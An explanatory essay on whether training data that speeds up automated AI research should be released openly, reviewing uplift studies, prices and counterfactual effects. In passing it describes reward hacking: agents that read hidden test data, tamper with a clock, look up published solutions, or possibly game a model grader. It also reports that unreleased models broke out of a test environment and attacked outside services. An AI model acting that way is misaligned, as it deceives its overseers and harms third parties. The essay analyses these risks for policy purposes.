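# Should training data that speeds up automated AI research be released openly?

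## What is this training data, and why is its release disputed?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the scientific and engineering work that improves AI systems. At the leading companies, agents now do a good part of that work. Agents are language models that run code, edit files and pursue a goal for hours. They learn to do this work partly from research-task data, which here means material that people build for the purpose, such as machine learning tasks with automatic scoring and records of agents working through them.

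Most of this training data stays private. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered answers from 18 people at startups and AI labs and described a growing market that remains "largely behind closed doors". Labs also build such data in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential and partly because they already employ experts in fields like AI research. A developer who releases a good collection openly therefore makes it available to people who might otherwise not have it. Whether that is wise depends a good deal on how the data works.

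### How an agent learns to do research

In one small task, for example, an agent receives a script that trains a small language model for ten minutes on a fixed body of text. The prompt gives the agent two hours to change the script so that the trained model predicts unseen text better.

The environment is the software setting in which the agent makes its attempt, including its files, tools and limits. Here it is a machine with the script, the text, a command line, one graphics processor and a clock. The grader is the program or model that scores the attempt. Here it runs the submitted script on a clean machine, checks that training still finishes in ten minutes, and measures the model's average error on text the agent never saw. If the original script reaches an error of 3.50 and a good human solution reaches 3.30, the grader can score an attempt by the fraction of that gap it closes, so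 a script that reaches 3.40 earns 0.5.

The agent reads the script and runs it once for a baseline. It guesses that the learning rate is too low and raises it, and the error falls. The agent then tries a larger batch of text per step, runs out of memory, undoes the change and submits. A trajectory is the step-by-step record of the agent's reasoning, its commands and their results.

Real tasks look much like this. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, published a pilot called *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, which gave people eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight.

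Post-training follows a language model's first large training run and shapes its behaviour and abilities. During post-training, developers use two main methods to teach the model skills from tasks and trajectories.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer keeps the trajectories that scored well and trains a model to imitate the agent's steps in them, one word fragment at a time. Those trajectories often come from a stronger model, called the teacher, and training on a teacher's outputs is called distillation. A model can learn something from a single good trajectory. One startup founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the frontier lean towards supervised fine-tuning because large reinforcement learning systems are hard to build.

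Reinforcement learning needs the live environment. The model attempts the same task many times, the grader scores every attempt, and the training algorithm makes the steps in the better attempts more likely. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), judges each attempt against the others in its group. If attempt *i* earns reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, its advantage is

*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

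Four attempts that score 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 have a mean of 0.4 and get advantages of about −1.18, −0.59, 0.29 and 1.47. The algorithm pushes the model away from the first two attempts and towards the last two, most strongly towards the best one. If all four score zero, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing. Difficulty therefore matters a lot to people who buy tasks. Several buyers Barber and Denain interviewed wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3% of the time at the start.

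A model can also earn a high score without doing the work. In the small task above, an agent might find the hidden test text and train on it, or tamper with the clock. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees ranked resistance to it first among the qualities of a good environment. One interviewee described models that search for a published solution or find the bug fix in a later version of the code repository.

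### What a developer can release

"Releasing the data" can mean publishing any of five things, and a developer can publish one while keeping the others.

| Artefact | In the small task | What a recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Task descriptions | The prompt, the time limit and the starting script | Set the same problem for people or agents, after writing a grader |
| Environments with graders | The packaged machine and the scoring program | Run reinforcement learning, test agents, collect new trajectories |
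| Trajectories | Records of attempts, successful or failed | Fine-tune a model by imitation, or study how agents behave |
| Post-training data mixture | The full blend of data for post-training, in which research tasks may be one ingredient | Reproduce or alter the post-training of a whole model |
| Pipeline code | Programs that write new tasks, run a teacher model on them and filter the results | Make more of everything above |

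A set of trajectories is fixed, and its quality is limited by the agent that produced it. An environment can keep producing new trajectories as models improve, and pipeline code can produce new environments. Much of the labour goes into the graders. Barber and Denain heard prices of roughly $200 to $2,000 per task, with rare cases near $20,000, and two founders said exclusive use costs four to five times as much.

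### How the data could speed up AI research

The data most obviously speeds up automated AI research by training the agents that do it. An agent that has practiced on a thousand training scripts should be more useful on the next one, and anyone who can run the resulting model benefits.

Agents also use the data in their experiments. Much AI research involves changing what a model learns from and measuring the effect. Given a published post-training mixture, an agent can remove one ingredient, retrain a small model, measure the difference and then try the next ingredient. Without the mixture, it would first have to assemble something comparable. Epoch AI's breakdown of AI research and development (R&D), which OpenAI uses to classify its own agents' work, includes both building datasets and writing code as phases of the work.

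Trajectories are mostly used to train agents, data mixtures are mostly used in experiments, and environments with graders are used for both. A dataset could therefore save its users months of work even if it does little to improve an agent's skill. A test that only measures the skill of a model trained on the data would miss this benefit.

### How far automation has come

How much this matters depends on how much AI research the agents can already do. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held an expert workshop on AI R&D automation, which it defined broadly as any use of AI that accelerates AI R&D. Participants disagreed about whether progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. They also doubted that new data would settle the question, because people on each side start from different assumptions about how AI research works. According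 to the workshop report, public evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

METR's standard measure of AI models is the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task typically takes people. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

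The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful. This is roughly what one would expect from training with automatic graders, which work best where a program can check the answer.

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People still set the priorities, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed at least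 one human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

A November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, described where the agents' performance remains uneven. Citing it, Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the same data to argue that extrapolations from METR's trend far exceed what agents do in practice. At an 80% success rate, those extrapolations imply tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI sees in its own work.

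Many of the people closest to this work are uneasy about it. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that capabilities could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, while competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, listed staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the signatories, whose number later passed 1,300. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed. In September he went further and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

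The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, examined the letter in August 2026 and identified three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI R&D, that this would pose serious risks, and that building an option to pace it is a good response. IFP judged the automation claim uncertain but empirically supported. For example, on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. The claims about risk and pacing rest more on qualitative argument, but IFP took them seriously enough to recommend 23 preparatory measures. It also proposed conditional pacing, in which a company that crossed a set threshold for dangerous automated research would have its resources steered towards safety work or towards spreading existing AI.

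IFP found limited and mixed evidence on whether automation was already speeding up AI progress as a whole. Anthropic's own benchmarking showed its recent Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August.

Newer evidence leans towards a speed-up, at least at one company. METR staff spent months inside Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR but not on that project, summarised the result in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She wrote that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast over the past year as before, and that AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted. Cotra reckons that this takes a far larger boost to research labour, perhaps tenfold, because progress also depends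 on computing power for training models and running experiments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a wide range around the doubling, about 1.3 to 3 times. The published measurement is an internal Anthropic index, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check whether AI explains the faster pace. A doubling also does not mean that runaway progress will follow. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks full automation is nearer than he had supposed but that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold progress back.

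### The dispute

One argument for open release is that if research agents are going to build the next generation of AI systems, people outside the companies need to know how those agents learn, including how they learn to cheat their graders. That is hard to study without the tasks and trajectories themselves. IFP concluded that a proper evaluation of automated research needs more than open letters and private company studies. The frontier companies already make this data, so secrecy may mostly shut out academics and small safety groups. IFP also counts concentrated power among the dangers of automation, since a company could keep far stronger models for internal use than the public ever sees. Sharing the data would work against that concentration. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher, so data that trains one could help train the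 other.

Opponents of open release argue that a published dataset cannot be recalled. It goes to careful and careless developers alike, and if good environments are as much of a bottleneck as Barber and Denain found, free ones could help weaker developers catch up. Anthropic evidently thinks this kind of knowledge is valuable to rivals, since it described its redactions to METR's report as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Faster progress also leaves less time to build defences, and developers' control over their models is already imperfect. In July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Alignment research might speed up too, but OpenAI says it cannot assume that safety will keep pace. If governments later want to slow automated research, they will find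 it harder once many people have copies of the data needed to train research agents. Someone who accepts all these arguments could still favour giving vetted researchers access, and object only to open release.

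## How much does the data improve AI systems at research?

Both sides of this dispute assume that research-task data makes agents noticeably better at AI research. The published evidence mostly supports this assumption for small open models, though the size of the gain varies a lot between studies. There is very little evidence about frontier models.

Uplift is how much a dataset improves a model's measured performance, compared with the same model without it. This comparison is needed because an agent's score also depends on the base model, the time allowed and the harness, the software that calls the model repeatedly and runs its tools. A good harness can greatly raise a mediocre model's score.

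### Imitating a stronger agent

In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) generated both the tasks and the trajectories automatically. They asked GPT-5 for 1,000 machine learning topics, such as spotting anomalies in tables. For each topic, GPT-5 proposed a task and a dataset, and a search program looked for the closest real dataset on Hugging Face. The search found no suitable dataset for 86 topics, which left 914 candidates.

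GPT-5 then wrote the starting code and scoring script for each candidate and attempted the task itself. If the attempt crashed or returned no usable score, GPT-5 repaired the code or rewrote it from scratch, then tried again. The researchers kept the 555 environments that ran from start to finish and discarded the other 359. This check only establishes that an environment runs, and no human reads the tasks as part of it, so some of the 555 may be trivial or confused.

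Next, GPT-5 attempted each task up to 256 times. It consistently improved on the starting code in 175 tasks, sometimes improved on it in 185, and never did in 195. The attempts produced about 34,000 trajectories. The researchers kept about 17,000 that scored well and were short enough for a small model to process in full. They then fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model family, to imitate these trajectories.

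They tested the results on two existing benchmarks. MLGym has 13 tasks and a combined score called AUP, and MLAgentBench has different tasks and code. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of three evaluation runs.

| Model size (parameters) | MLGym, before | MLGym, after | Relative gain | MLAgentBench, before | MLAgentBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.911 ± 0.010 | 0.963 ± 0.024 | 5.7% | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.101 ± 0.100 |
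| 8 billion | 0.892 ± 0.037 | 0.973 ± 0.066 | 9.1% | 0.044 ± 0.077 | 0.215 ± 0.212 |
| 14 billion | 0.929 ± 0.020 | 0.984 ± 0.036 | 5.9% | 0.126 ± 0.127 | 0.420 ± 0.193 |

The trained models did better in all six comparisons, but three runs is a small sample and the scores vary widely. On MLAgentBench, for example, the trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.43, 0.22 and zero. When the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, the MLGym gains were 4.4% for the 8-billion model and 4.0% for the 14-billion model, so the 9.1% gain was probably partly luck.

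Much of the improvement comes from finishing the task at all. On three of the MLGym tasks, all games or control problems, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model never produced a valid result in three runs, while the trained one did every time. Untrained models tended to repeat the same useless edit until they ran out of turns. Escaping that loop is a real skill, but Cai and colleagues found that frontier models already have it.

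Some of the scores also look wrong. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs to classify, the trained 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models each averaged 0.667 over three runs, one of which failed and counted as zero. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so the other two runs must have been perfect, which is implausible on that dataset. The agents may have found the test labels, or the scoring may have a bug. Either way, an unknown part of the measured gain may not reflect research skill.

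The gains did not depend entirely on a proprietary teacher. The researchers kept the 555 environments but used Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, to write 6,000 trajectories. Student models trained on the 2,100 that passed filtering improved by 3.0% (8 billion parameters) and 3.2% (14 billion). Both figures are uncertain. The 8-billion model improved in one evaluation run, got worse in another and barely changed in the third. The training set was also about an eighth the size of the one from the proprietary teacher, so the smaller gain could reflect fewer examples as much as a weaker teacher. GPT-5 had still made and checked all the tasks, so nobody has yet shown that open models could run the whole pipeline.

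### More tasks, and reinforcement learning

*Frontis-MA1* (July 2026), from researchers at Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, reports a much larger gain. It describes 5,758 environments, most built from datasets and past competitions on Kaggle, a site where data scientists compete to make the best predictions. The researchers first fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on 26,259 examples of good solutions and useful revisions by stronger models. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, basing rewards on the results of running its programs.

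The main test was MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 Kaggle competitions excluded from the training data. With the same harness and 12 hours per competition, the model would have won a medal in 39.4% of them before training and 60.6% after. That is between four and five more competitions, averaged over three runs. A second Qwen model, with 30 billion parameters, went from 34.9% to 53.0% after the same kind of training.

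This is the clearest published case of a large uplift, though part of the uplift probably comes from how closely the training tasks resemble the test. About 87% of the training tasks involve classification or regression, which means predicting a category or a number, and so do most Kaggle competitions. On NatureBench Lite, which is less like Kaggle, the trained model matched the best known result on 70% of tasks, compared with 50% for the untrained one. Changing only the harness raised the score on that benchmark more, from 20% to 50%. Someone who downloaded the tasks and trajectories without the search program would therefore miss much of the benefit.

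### Training research judgement

Much research has no answer key like the one in a Kaggle competition, and in METR's tests, models did worst where they had to use judgement. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to train some of that judgement by having an agent reproduce published results.

The Replica collection draws on 100 well-known papers. Each task hides one results figure from a paper, and the agent has to run experiments that recreate it. The agent gets the rest of the paper, internet access, one hour, and one-seventh of a data-centre GPU. The original experiments often used far more computing power, so the agent must decide how to shrink them without losing what they were meant to test. The researchers used 242 tasks from machine learning papers for training and held out 68 from papers that apply AI to other sciences.

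Faraday is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning. It plans the work and leaves most of the coding to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex runs GPT-5.5, which is probably more than a hundred times larger than Faraday.

Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the tasks it was trained on and 60% of the held-out ones. The held-out figure is the better guide to how Faraday would do on new tasks. On the held-out tasks, it led Claude by an average of 6% and GPT-5.5 by 8%.

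The lead seems to come from training. Before training, the same Qwen model with the same access to Codex was the weakest agent in the comparison. The researchers also automatically rewrote GPT-5.5's instructions over 24 rounds, based on its past failures, but this barely narrowed the gap. In one task, GPT-5.5 working alone steered a small network towards the published result and then picked a favourable version of it. Faraday stopped its coding agent from building the network by hand and found a way to train it.

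All these scores come from another model, however. For each task, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a rubric, a list of criteria for a good replication, without seeing the hidden figure. GPT-5.5 then spent ten minutes inspecting the agent's code, results and full trajectory alongside the original figure. It gave a score between 0 and 1 for each of five qualities and averaged them:

- how closely the new figure matches the original
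- how well the results support the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing budget
- whether it followed the rules and did not cheat

To check this grader, the researchers asked people with doctoral training in the field to rank six attempts at the same task. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which for two rankings without ties is

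τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The grader's correlation with human rankings was only 0.19, so they put about 60% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by guessing. Two humans agreed with each other at 0.30, or about 65% of pairs. The grader was much more consistent with itself, at 0.66.

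That is probably less bad than it sounds, because the researchers chose the ten tasks in this check where the rubric grader and a simpler grader disagreed most. Agreement on ordinary tasks may well be higher, but they did not measure it. When the two graders disagreed about a pair of attempts, people sided with the rubric grader 63% of the time, which could be chance (p = 0.109).

A weak grader is a particular problem here because Faraday trained against it for hundreds of steps, while Claude and GPT-5.5 did not. Some of Faraday's lead could come from learning to score well with this grader.

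A second human study used only cases in which the grader had already scored Faraday's attempt at least 0.2 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than attempts by both Claude and GPT-5.5. People compared the three attempts without knowing which was which, and they put Faraday's first in 29 of 41 rankings, when chance would give about 14. So people usually agree with the grader when it scores Faraday clearly ahead. The study doesn't show what they would think of a typical attempt, and Falck and colleagues warn against inferring an average preference from it. Measuring that preference would take a random sample of tasks.

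### Data as an ingredient in experiments

In the studies so far, the data trained the research agent. Agents can also use data in their own experiments, and the best evidence on this comes from *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Four Claude Opus 5.5 agents were given eight GPUs each and a single goal of raising Qwen3-4B-Base's score on six kinds of task as high as possible. Qwen3-4B-Base had not had any post-training. The agents could use public datasets, problems they generated themselves and outputs from their own models. They could not call a stronger model as a teacher, and no human gave them research advice.

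After 104 hours and about $12,000 in computing costs, the team had raised the model's average score from 15.9 to 67.3. On a separate set of tests that the agents did not know existed, it rose from 9.2 to 48.2. The post-trained version from Qwen, the model's maker, scored 66.5 and 47.9. These differences are well within the noise, so the agents matched Qwen's version on average. An unusually strong result on a text-based household game raised their average, and they fell behind Qwen's version on logic and mathematics. Qwen's versions that specialise in long reasoning still scored higher.

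The agents had access to 447 public datasets, of which they looked at 43 and used 27. Within the first hour, all four had chosen the same main source, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a public collection of long reasoning examples that its publishers had distilled from a stronger model. It made up between 76% and 87% of the public data in each agent's first training mixture. So although the agents had no teacher model, they relied heavily on the output of one.

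The campaign gives only a hint of how much that one collection mattered. At hour 36, one agent noticed that all the team's models descended from the same data, and started again from the raw model with other sources. The new model stalled near 55 when the team's best was near 62, and the agent dropped it. This was not a controlled comparison, because the team had already spent many more hours refining its main line of models. Zhou and colleagues point out that no agent compared two data sources with everything else held equal. This evidence also comes from a single campaign with one small model.

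Still, the agents got most of the way quickly, using material that anyone can download. They passed 60 on the main tests within the first day. Without good public data, they would have had to produce their own examples from a raw model that could barely do the tasks. I expect that would have been much slower, but no one has run the comparison.

### Where research data ends and coding data begins

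AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled consists of general reasoning examples rather than research tasks, yet it helped the agents' project more than any other dataset. The same difficulty arises with data that trains agents.

*Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) presents OpenThoughts-Agent, an open collection of 100,000 examples of agents doing general computer work. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on this data raised its average score from 22.8% to 44.8% across seven benchmarks, which included fixing bugs in real software, using a command line, and answering questions about finance and medical records. The best earlier model fine-tuned from Qwen3-32B on open data scored 40.9%, with more than twice as many examples.

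The choice of tasks mattered more than any other decision. The researchers compared 95 sources of tasks by training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples for each. Scores on a bug-fixing test ranged from zero to 32%. The best sources included artificially created software bugs and questions posted on a help site for computer users. A mixture of the top four sources did better overall than the best one alone. The researchers published the training sets, the pipeline, the models and the data from their experiments.

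None of the seven benchmarks directly measures AI research, though a few of the command-line tasks involve machine learning. But an agent that can find a bug, read an error message and change its approach has much of what it needs to run an experiment. Small models' most visible gain from ML-AutoResearch was that they stopped repeating edits that did not work, and ordinary coding trajectories could presumably teach that too.

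Collections with "research" in the name contain a lot of ordinary engineering. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) comes with 169 trajectories on 13 tasks. In one task, the agent has to design a way of training a strong model on a weaker model's labels, which is AI research. In two others, which any software company might set, it has to serve requests to a language model faster and improve a program that reads Persian and Bengali text from images.

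Comparing the effects of coding data and research-task data would require training copies of one model on equal amounts of each, then testing them all on research tasks. None of these studies did so, and a dataset's label is currently a poor guide to how much it improves a model at research. If most of the benefit comes from coding data, holding back research-task data would achieve little, because large coding collections are already public. The case for treating research-task data separately would be stronger if it gave much more benefit than coding data.

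### Frontier models and real research results

The trained models above have at most 35 billion parameters. Studies of frontier models test finished products. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), for example, compares seven frontier models across 756 attempts at 36 long AI research and development tasks. It cannot show what any training data contributed, because nobody outside the companies has versions of those models trained without that data. One of the seven is a version of DeepSeek V4. Raoof and colleagues note that the report on DeepSeek V4 covers the model's training data in two paragraphs.

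The data may improve frontier models less, because they already finish their tasks and avoid editing loops, and they have no stronger public teacher to imitate. But reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher. It only needs tasks that the model solves some of the time, as GPT-5 did with 185 of the 555 ML-AutoResearch tasks. Newer models would probably find fewer of these difficult, but a pipeline can make harder tasks. Faraday suggests another way to get gains, since a small trained model got better replications out of GPT-5.5 without changing GPT-5.5.

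The other limitation is that an agent can do better on benchmarks, such as by winning more Kaggle medals, without producing anything that helps build a better model. In an October study closer to real research, *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose changes to how other language models are built and trained. They scored each proposal by implementing it, training the target model from scratch and measuring how much better it predicted unseen text.

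*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) reports that training on predicted experimental outcomes can match or beat training on real ones. Running a real experiment for every proposal during reinforcement learning would have been far too expensive, at an estimated cost of over $16 million. The researchers instead had a second language model predict how well each proposal would work, based on records of real experiments, and used the predictions as rewards. From time to time, they ran some of the highest-rated proposals and added the outcomes to the records, to keep the proposing model from drifting towards ideas that were rated highly but did not work.

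The table shows the average gain on held-out tasks for the standard kind of language model, which writes text one piece at a time. Gains are measured in thousandths of a bit per byte of text, and a negative number means the proposals made the target model worse.

| Who proposed the changes | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | −7.9 |
| Qwen, with 300 experiment records in its prompt | 4.0 |
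| Qwen, fine-tuned to imitate the proposals in those records | −12.2 |
| GPT-6-sol, a frontier OpenAI model | 6.5 |
| GPT-6-sol, with the 300 records in its prompt | 6.2 |
| Qwen, trained with predicted rewards | 17.1 |

The trained model's average was well over twice that of GPT-6-sol, but its advantage was uneven. It beat GPT-6-sol with the records in only 52% of direct comparisons, so most of its lead must come from a minority of large differences. It won 72% of the comparisons on diffusion language models, which refine many words at once. About 39% of its proposals did harm, compared with 30% for GPT-6-sol with the records.

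The small amount of data is perhaps the most striking finding for a decision about release. The process began with 100 records of real experiments and added more as it ran, at a lower total cost than the 300 records in the table. A collection that small could be mistaken for a spreadsheet of old results. Yet training the same Qwen model to imitate the 300 records made it worse than no training at all. The value of the records depended heavily on the training method, so a developer who tested such a dataset with simple fine-tuning could wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

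Even this study measures only one narrow kind of research. A training run in the researchers' cost estimate uses a 486-million-parameter model, and improvements at that size do not always carry over to much larger models. Lin and colleagues also compared each change with a fixed starting recipe, and a good human team might have found the same improvement in an afternoon.

A more direct test would repeat METR's randomised pilot with two versions of the same frontier model, one trained on a given dataset and one trained without it. Only a company with a frontier model could run that experiment, and none has published such a test.

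## Who would gain from an open release that could not get the data anyway?

The decision should depend on the counterfactual effect of a release, which is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Releasing even a dataset that greatly improved frontier models would change little if everyone who wanted it would soon have had something as good anyway.

### A rough estimate

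To estimate how far a release moves the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems of the day, one can multiply three numbers:

months of frontier progress gained = uplift × months until an equal substitute exists × share of frontier progress made by developers who lack one.

Uplift in this formula is how much faster the data makes a developer's AI research as a whole, which is much harder to raise than a benchmark score. Suppose that it is 5%, that a substitute appears after four months, and that developers who lack one make 10% of frontier progress. Then the release gains

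0.05 × 4 × 0.10 = 0.02 months,

or about 15 hours. Suppose instead that the data speeds up research by 20%, that nothing equal appears for a year, and that every developer lacks it, including the leading companies. Then the gain is

0.20 × 12 × 1.00 = 2.4 months.

Both cases are illustrations, one with low inputs and one with high. Their results differ by a factor of 120, and no one knows enough to say with confidence where a real dataset would fall.

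The uplift is a guess, because no one has published a measurement of it for a company's whole research programme. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace at Anthropic took perhaps a tenfold increase in research labour. If the same relationship holds for smaller changes, the pace grows roughly as labour to the power of 0.3, so a 5% faster pace takes about 18% more research labour and a 20% faster pace takes about 83% more. One public dataset is unlikely to add that much at a company that already trains its own research agents.

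The waiting time is easier to judge, because papers are dated. Cai and colleagues published ML-AutoResearch in March 2026, *Frontis-MA1* followed in July, and Falck and colleagues described Replica in August. In November, *Scientist World* (2026) presented a system whose agents turn published papers into research environments. A new collection or generator has therefore appeared every one to four months. But an agent that trains on Kaggle competitions practises different skills from one that replicates published figures, so someone has to judge which ones count as equal.

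The share is also a guess, but it is probably low for most datasets, because the companies that make most frontier progress are also best able to produce such data.

The formula treats all research alike, so it can't show whether safety work would gain as much as capability work. It also leaves out developers who catch up without advancing the frontier. A trailing lab that works 20% faster for 12 months ends up 2.4 months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, even if the leading labs gain nothing.

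### What the same data would cost to buy

The best public evidence on prices comes from Barber and Denain's interviews. Interviewees said that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each and that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. The table applies those figures to the 242 tasks that trained Faraday and the 555 environments in ML-AutoResearch. This assumes that the $200 to $2,000 range is for non-exclusive sales, which Barber and Denain do not specify.

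| | 242 tasks | 555 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At $200 each | $48,400 | $111,000 |
| At $2,000 each | $484,000 | $1.11 million |
| At $2,000 each, with exclusive use | $1.9–2.4 million | $4.4–5.6 million |
| Computing power to train on them | $581,000 | $1.33 million |

Mechanize, a start-up that builds environments, estimates that reinforcement learning takes about $2,400 of computing power per task. On that estimate, getting the tasks free saves 8% to 45% of the combined cost of tasks and training (last row). A group with a small model would spend less on training, so the tasks would make up a larger share of its costs.

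These are small sums for a large developer. One founder told Barber and Denain that contracts for environments often reach seven figures per quarter, so one such contract could cover either collection. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, about 900 times the price of 555 tasks at $2,000 each. OpenAI is projected to spend around $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026.

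This data isn't always for sale, though. Labs that build AI research tasks in-house keep their plans private and avoid paying a vendor's margin, and one founder had recently seen "substantially more in-housing". An outside buyer may therefore find plenty of coding and spreadsheet tasks on sale but few good AI research tasks.

The prices also leave out the work of managing experts and controlling quality, which interviewees said was harder than finding experts to write the tasks. A carefully checked collection could save its users more than its purchase price. Training on a poorly checked one could waste computing power.

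### Who lacks a substitute

The leading labs are the least likely to need a public dataset. They employ people who can write the tasks, and tasks quickly become too easy for their models. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that a lab might discard a task once its model passes it about 70% of the time. Frontier models may already pass many public tasks more often than that.

Even so, a small gain at the leading labs could outweigh a large gain elsewhere. If labs that make 90% of frontier progress became 1% faster for four months, the frontier would gain 0.036 months. That is nearly twice the total in the low case above, where the data helped only developers who make a tenth of the progress. A developer deciding on a release would need good reason to think the leading labs would gain almost nothing, and outsiders cannot check this because those labs keep their own data secret.

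Labs behind the frontier have more to gain. They tend to favour supervised fine-tuning, so ready-made trajectories from a strong teacher would suit them. Chinese developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are an important part of this group. But researchers in China can evidently make research-task data themselves. The team from Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University in Beijing described about ten times as many environments as Cai and colleagues did.

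Computing power may hold many of these labs back more than data does. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor for progress" and thinks it may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish. A lab that can't afford many experiments benefits less from an agent that is good at proposing them.

The effect on start-ups depends on what they sell. A start-up that trains models could save a few hundred thousand dollars and the time it takes to commission tasks. A researcher at one small lab told Barber and Denain of contracts worth $300,000 to $500,000, about what Replica's training tasks would cost at the top of the usual price range. A start-up that sells environments would face a free competitor, and might respond by offering harder tasks or more exclusive deals.

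Academic groups are the least able to pay. Even the lowest figure in the table is a lot of money for many university projects, and few could also hire a team to check the tasks. Academic groups would probably gain the most from an open release relative to what they have now. The formula gives their gains almost no weight because they train few frontier models, but every lab can use the methods they publish.

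### Are better environments already part of the trend?

The high case depends on the leading labs speeding up a great deal. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave a reason to doubt this in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He was responding to people who thought that companies had so far trained on crude reinforcement learning (RL) environments, and that progress would jump once they bought good ones.

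Greenblatt replied that improvements in environments were already "priced in". Long-running trends in AI add up many hard-won advances, and each can look to insiders as if it will break the trend. He expected better environments to drive a substantial part of progress over the next year or two, as he thought they had in late 2024 and 2025, but not to push progress much above trend. Even if companies had only just begun to take environments seriously, they would have to take the effort from other work that was probably not much less useful.

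By his figures, one release is also small beside what a leading company can buy. A billion dollars would pay for a million environments at $1,000 each, and a release of 555 is less than 0.1% of that. If spending that much only keeps a company on trend, a few hundred free tasks are unlikely to push it above trend.

The argument is weaker for everyone but the leaders. An advance can be part of the trend and still be necessary, and Greenblatt himself says that progress would have slowed without such advances. A lab that could not get better environments would presumably fall behind, so a free collection could matter to it even if it did nothing for the leaders.

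Progress since then has also been faster than he expected. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI R&D by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. (SWE stands for software engineering.) He cited models that beat his expectations, larger gains from good harnesses, and a coming increase in computing power for training, but not a sudden improvement in environments.

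METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled is a harder test of the idea that progress stays on trend. Mowshowitz reports that METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Greenblatt says better environments were already driving progress during part of that period, so something more has contributed since.

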